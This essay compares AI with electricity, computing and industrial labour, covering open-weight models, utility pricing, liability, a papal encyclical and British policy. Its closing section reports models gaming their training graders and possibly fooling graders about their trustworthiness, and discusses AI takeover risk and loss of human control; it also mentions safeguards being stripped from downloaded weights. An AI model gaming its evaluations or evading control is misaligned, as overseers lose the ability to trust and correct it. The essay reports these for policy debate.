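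The lead is also hard to protect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. A competitor can't copy a chip factory by buying its chips, so this supports Karpathy's doubts about the factory comparison, at least for the models themselves.

The supply of computing power does look like Karpathy's chip factory, since Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Mozilla found that computing cost was the obstacle developers named most often when they tried to use open models. Many firms rent computing power instead of buying their own. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. Cloutier and colleagues estimate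 that this was twice the volume developers were sending through OpenAI's service at the end of March.

Models that can run on personal machines are still well behind the best ones. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leading model on another index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. The best open model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader. If AI is repeating the history of computing, it is still in the time-sharing era, when users shared central computers, though firms can now choose which shared system to use.

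### The fear of dependence

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. IANS reports that the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing.

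The chairmen of the two House committees, both Republicans, compare this with the spread of telephone equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural networks kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

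DoorDash's answers suggest that most of the models would be much easier to replace than a radio on a phone mast. But they would be harder to find, because a firm can rename a model and build it into a product, as Anysphere did. The House Homeland Security Committee also points out that Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It adds that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

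A power company can cut off a customer who won't accept a price rise, but a firm that has downloaded an AI model can keep running it. The developer's leverage comes from the customer's need for the next version. That leverage may be strong, since models go out of date within months, but customers would run out of alternatives only if American and Chinese developers both stopped releasing good open models.

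### Selling by the meter

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he wants to sell AI as a utility. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* quotes him telling an infrastructure conference that "people buy it from us on a meter", as they buy electricity or water. He also wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a promise he borrowed from the energy industry and admitted hadn't quite worked out there.

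The price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling far faster than the price of electricity ever did. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. The table compares this with the older price falls that David and Triplett cited.

| | Total fall in price | Period | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
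| Electricity, from 1899 | About 35-fold | 49 years | 7% |
| Computing power | More than 2,000-fold | About 45 years | About 16% |
| AI at GPT-4's level | About 60-fold | 45 months | About 66% |

This supports the computing comparison, though few customers still want a model only as good as GPT-4. People who want the newest models can pay more every year even as each level of ability gets cheaper. DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold in August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Gizmodo notes that when demand outgrows the supply of computing power, companies have to charge more or turn customers away.

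Governments regulate electricity companies because their customers depend on the service and can't easily get it elsewhere, not because it is metered, as taxi rides are too. In return, the companies can usually count on recovering their costs. OpenAI's executives have shown some interest in that kind of financial protection, though the utility comparison would presumably appeal to them less if a regulator set OpenAI's prices. Altman once said he expected the government to become the "insurer of last resort" for AI, and the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested federal guarantees for its data centres. Both later backed away from the idea.

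### Safety codes and universal access

Besides regulating the price of electricity, governments require safe wiring, and many have made sure that remote farms get connected even when this is unprofitable. The equivalent for AI would be technical standards, independent inspection and a duty to serve everyone.

A duty to serve everyone would change little at the moment, since free chatbots are already available to anyone with an internet connection. It could matter more if companies began keeping their best models from the public. According to the House committee, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was deemed too dangerous for general release in the spring of 2026. This differs from electricity, which power companies did not withhold from rural farms over fears of how farmers would use it.

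Safety codes work for wiring because engineers know how thick a wire must be to carry a given current without overheating. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI. In a letter of 29 November, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A regulator can still require tests and reports, but it can't yet specify a design that is safe to build.

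The utility approach suits data centres better. A British bill would bring them under the cyber-security rules for essential services such as energy and water, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules make sense whichever model a data centre is running.

### Patches and liability

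Software companies have mostly been free to release a product and fix it later, and their licences usually limit what they owe customers when it fails. This works well enough when faults do little harm and a patch can reach everyone quickly. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can replace it for every customer overnight, but a downloaded model stays the same unless its user changes it.

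Open weights keep prices down and protect customers from a monopoly, but they also make a recall impossible, which is a serious problem if the model is dangerous. The House committee reports that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anyone can download its weights and remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

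The committee chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The idea comes from software, where such lists help customers check whether a program contains a component with a known fault. An AI list would be cheap to produce, and it would have shown what Composer 2 was built on. A buyer could use it to learn where a model came from, but not how it will behave. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, which is much stricter than the usual treatment of software.

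Liability is harder to settle. If an agent built on a free Chinese model deletes a customer's records, a court could reasonably blame the developer that gave the model away, the American company that adapted the model and sold the agent, or the customer that gave the agent access to the records. Making the seller liable would give it a reason to test the model, and only the seller both profits from the product and knows how it was adapted. But that rule would leave nobody to sue when a firm downloads a model for its own use.

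### Rerum Novarum and Magnifica Humanitas

The Industrial Revolution led to labour rules such as limits on hours, factory inspection and insurance against injury, sickness and old age. The Catholic Church has connected that history to AI. On 15 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". It notes that he signed it 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour.

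Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of *Rerum Novarum*, and that the Church now faced another industrial revolution and the development of AI.

Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended private property against socialism, but it rejected the idea that a wage is fair just because a worker agreed to it. Leo argued that someone who accepts bad terms for fear of something worse is a victim of force. He held that wages should be enough to support a thrifty worker and that the state should protect people from excessive hours. He also defended workers' right to form associations, which could bargain for them and help members who fell ill or grew old. In 1981 John Paul II marked its ninetieth anniversary with *Laborem Exercens*, which argued that labour has priority over capital because tools exist to serve people.

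This approach doesn't depend on whether AI has one supplier or fifty. It would suggest giving employees a say before their firm introduces AI agents, limiting how much software can monitor them, and insuring them against the loss of their trade. An electricity regulator or a court hearing a software case would have little reason to consider any of these measures.

It also has weaknesses as a guide to AI. Labour law mostly protects people who have jobs, while the clearest harm in the American payroll data is to young people whom firms never hired. They have no employer to bargain with, and often too little work history to claim unemployment insurance. Many countries also fund social insurance from taxes on pay, which raise less money if more of national income goes to profits. And higher wages can speed up automation, as they did when handloom weavers' good pay made the power loom worth developing.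 A government that wanted to protect workers without making them more expensive to employ could fund social insurance by taxing profits instead of pay.

Responses to industrialization also came discouragingly late. *Rerum Novarum* appeared 122 years after Watt patented his engine, when British wages had already been rising for decades. Britain began inspecting factories earlier, in 1833, but that was still too late to protect many of the children who had worked in the early mills.

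### Systems that act on their own

All of these policies treat AI as something that people use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this "deeply wrong", because AI is not just a new tool and may take technical breakthroughs to control. An electric motor can injure someone, but it can't look for ways around its safety devices, as an AI might. The essay accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with older technologies.

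AI systems already do a lot of work without detailed direction. Faisal describes a letter in which the British institute points out that companies are using AI to develop new models and cites Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares.

Karpathy thinks of AI as software, but in his October 2025 interview with Patel he said the most likely outcome was a "gradual loss of control and understanding". People would add AI systems everywhere, and fewer and fewer people would understand how it all worked. Patel objected that people can lose understanding without losing control, since a president can have a great deal of power over things he doesn't understand. Karpathy agreed that losing understanding and losing control were different, but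 expected both to happen.

Karpathy imagined many competing systems that gradually became more independent, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. Even if each system still acted for somebody, society could lose control of the results because nobody would be directing the competition. Similarly, a stock market can crash even when every trading program follows its owner's instructions. Karpathy said he was far into unknown territory and called this the kind of science fiction he would write.

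Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he developed the method of training models from human feedback. He later led AI safety at a US government institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions that matter, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

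Field (2026) worries in *'Sock puppets'* that models are learning to game the grading they get in training. The same weakness limits training on verifiable tasks, but here the model might be fooling its graders about whether it can be trusted.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates a roughly one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the chance of an actual takeover at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). If both figures cover roughly the same period, they imply about a 30% chance that such a system, if built, would take over in that time. These are an expert's judgements about something that has never happened, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But even a much smaller risk would be far outside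 what electrical codes or software licences were designed to handle. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, reject the view of it as something that acts by itself. The disagreement affects policy because rules for a tool can focus on its users, while rules for something that acts by itself must also set out who can stop it and how.

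The British government has moved towards the second kind of rule. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and the public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

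Inspections and incident reports have long been normal for power stations, aircraft and factories, so governments know how to require them. Human control is harder to require because, according to the government's experts, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will do what its developers intend. A company can shut down a closed model that runs in its own data centres, but no company or government can switch off every copy of an open model once people have downloaded it.
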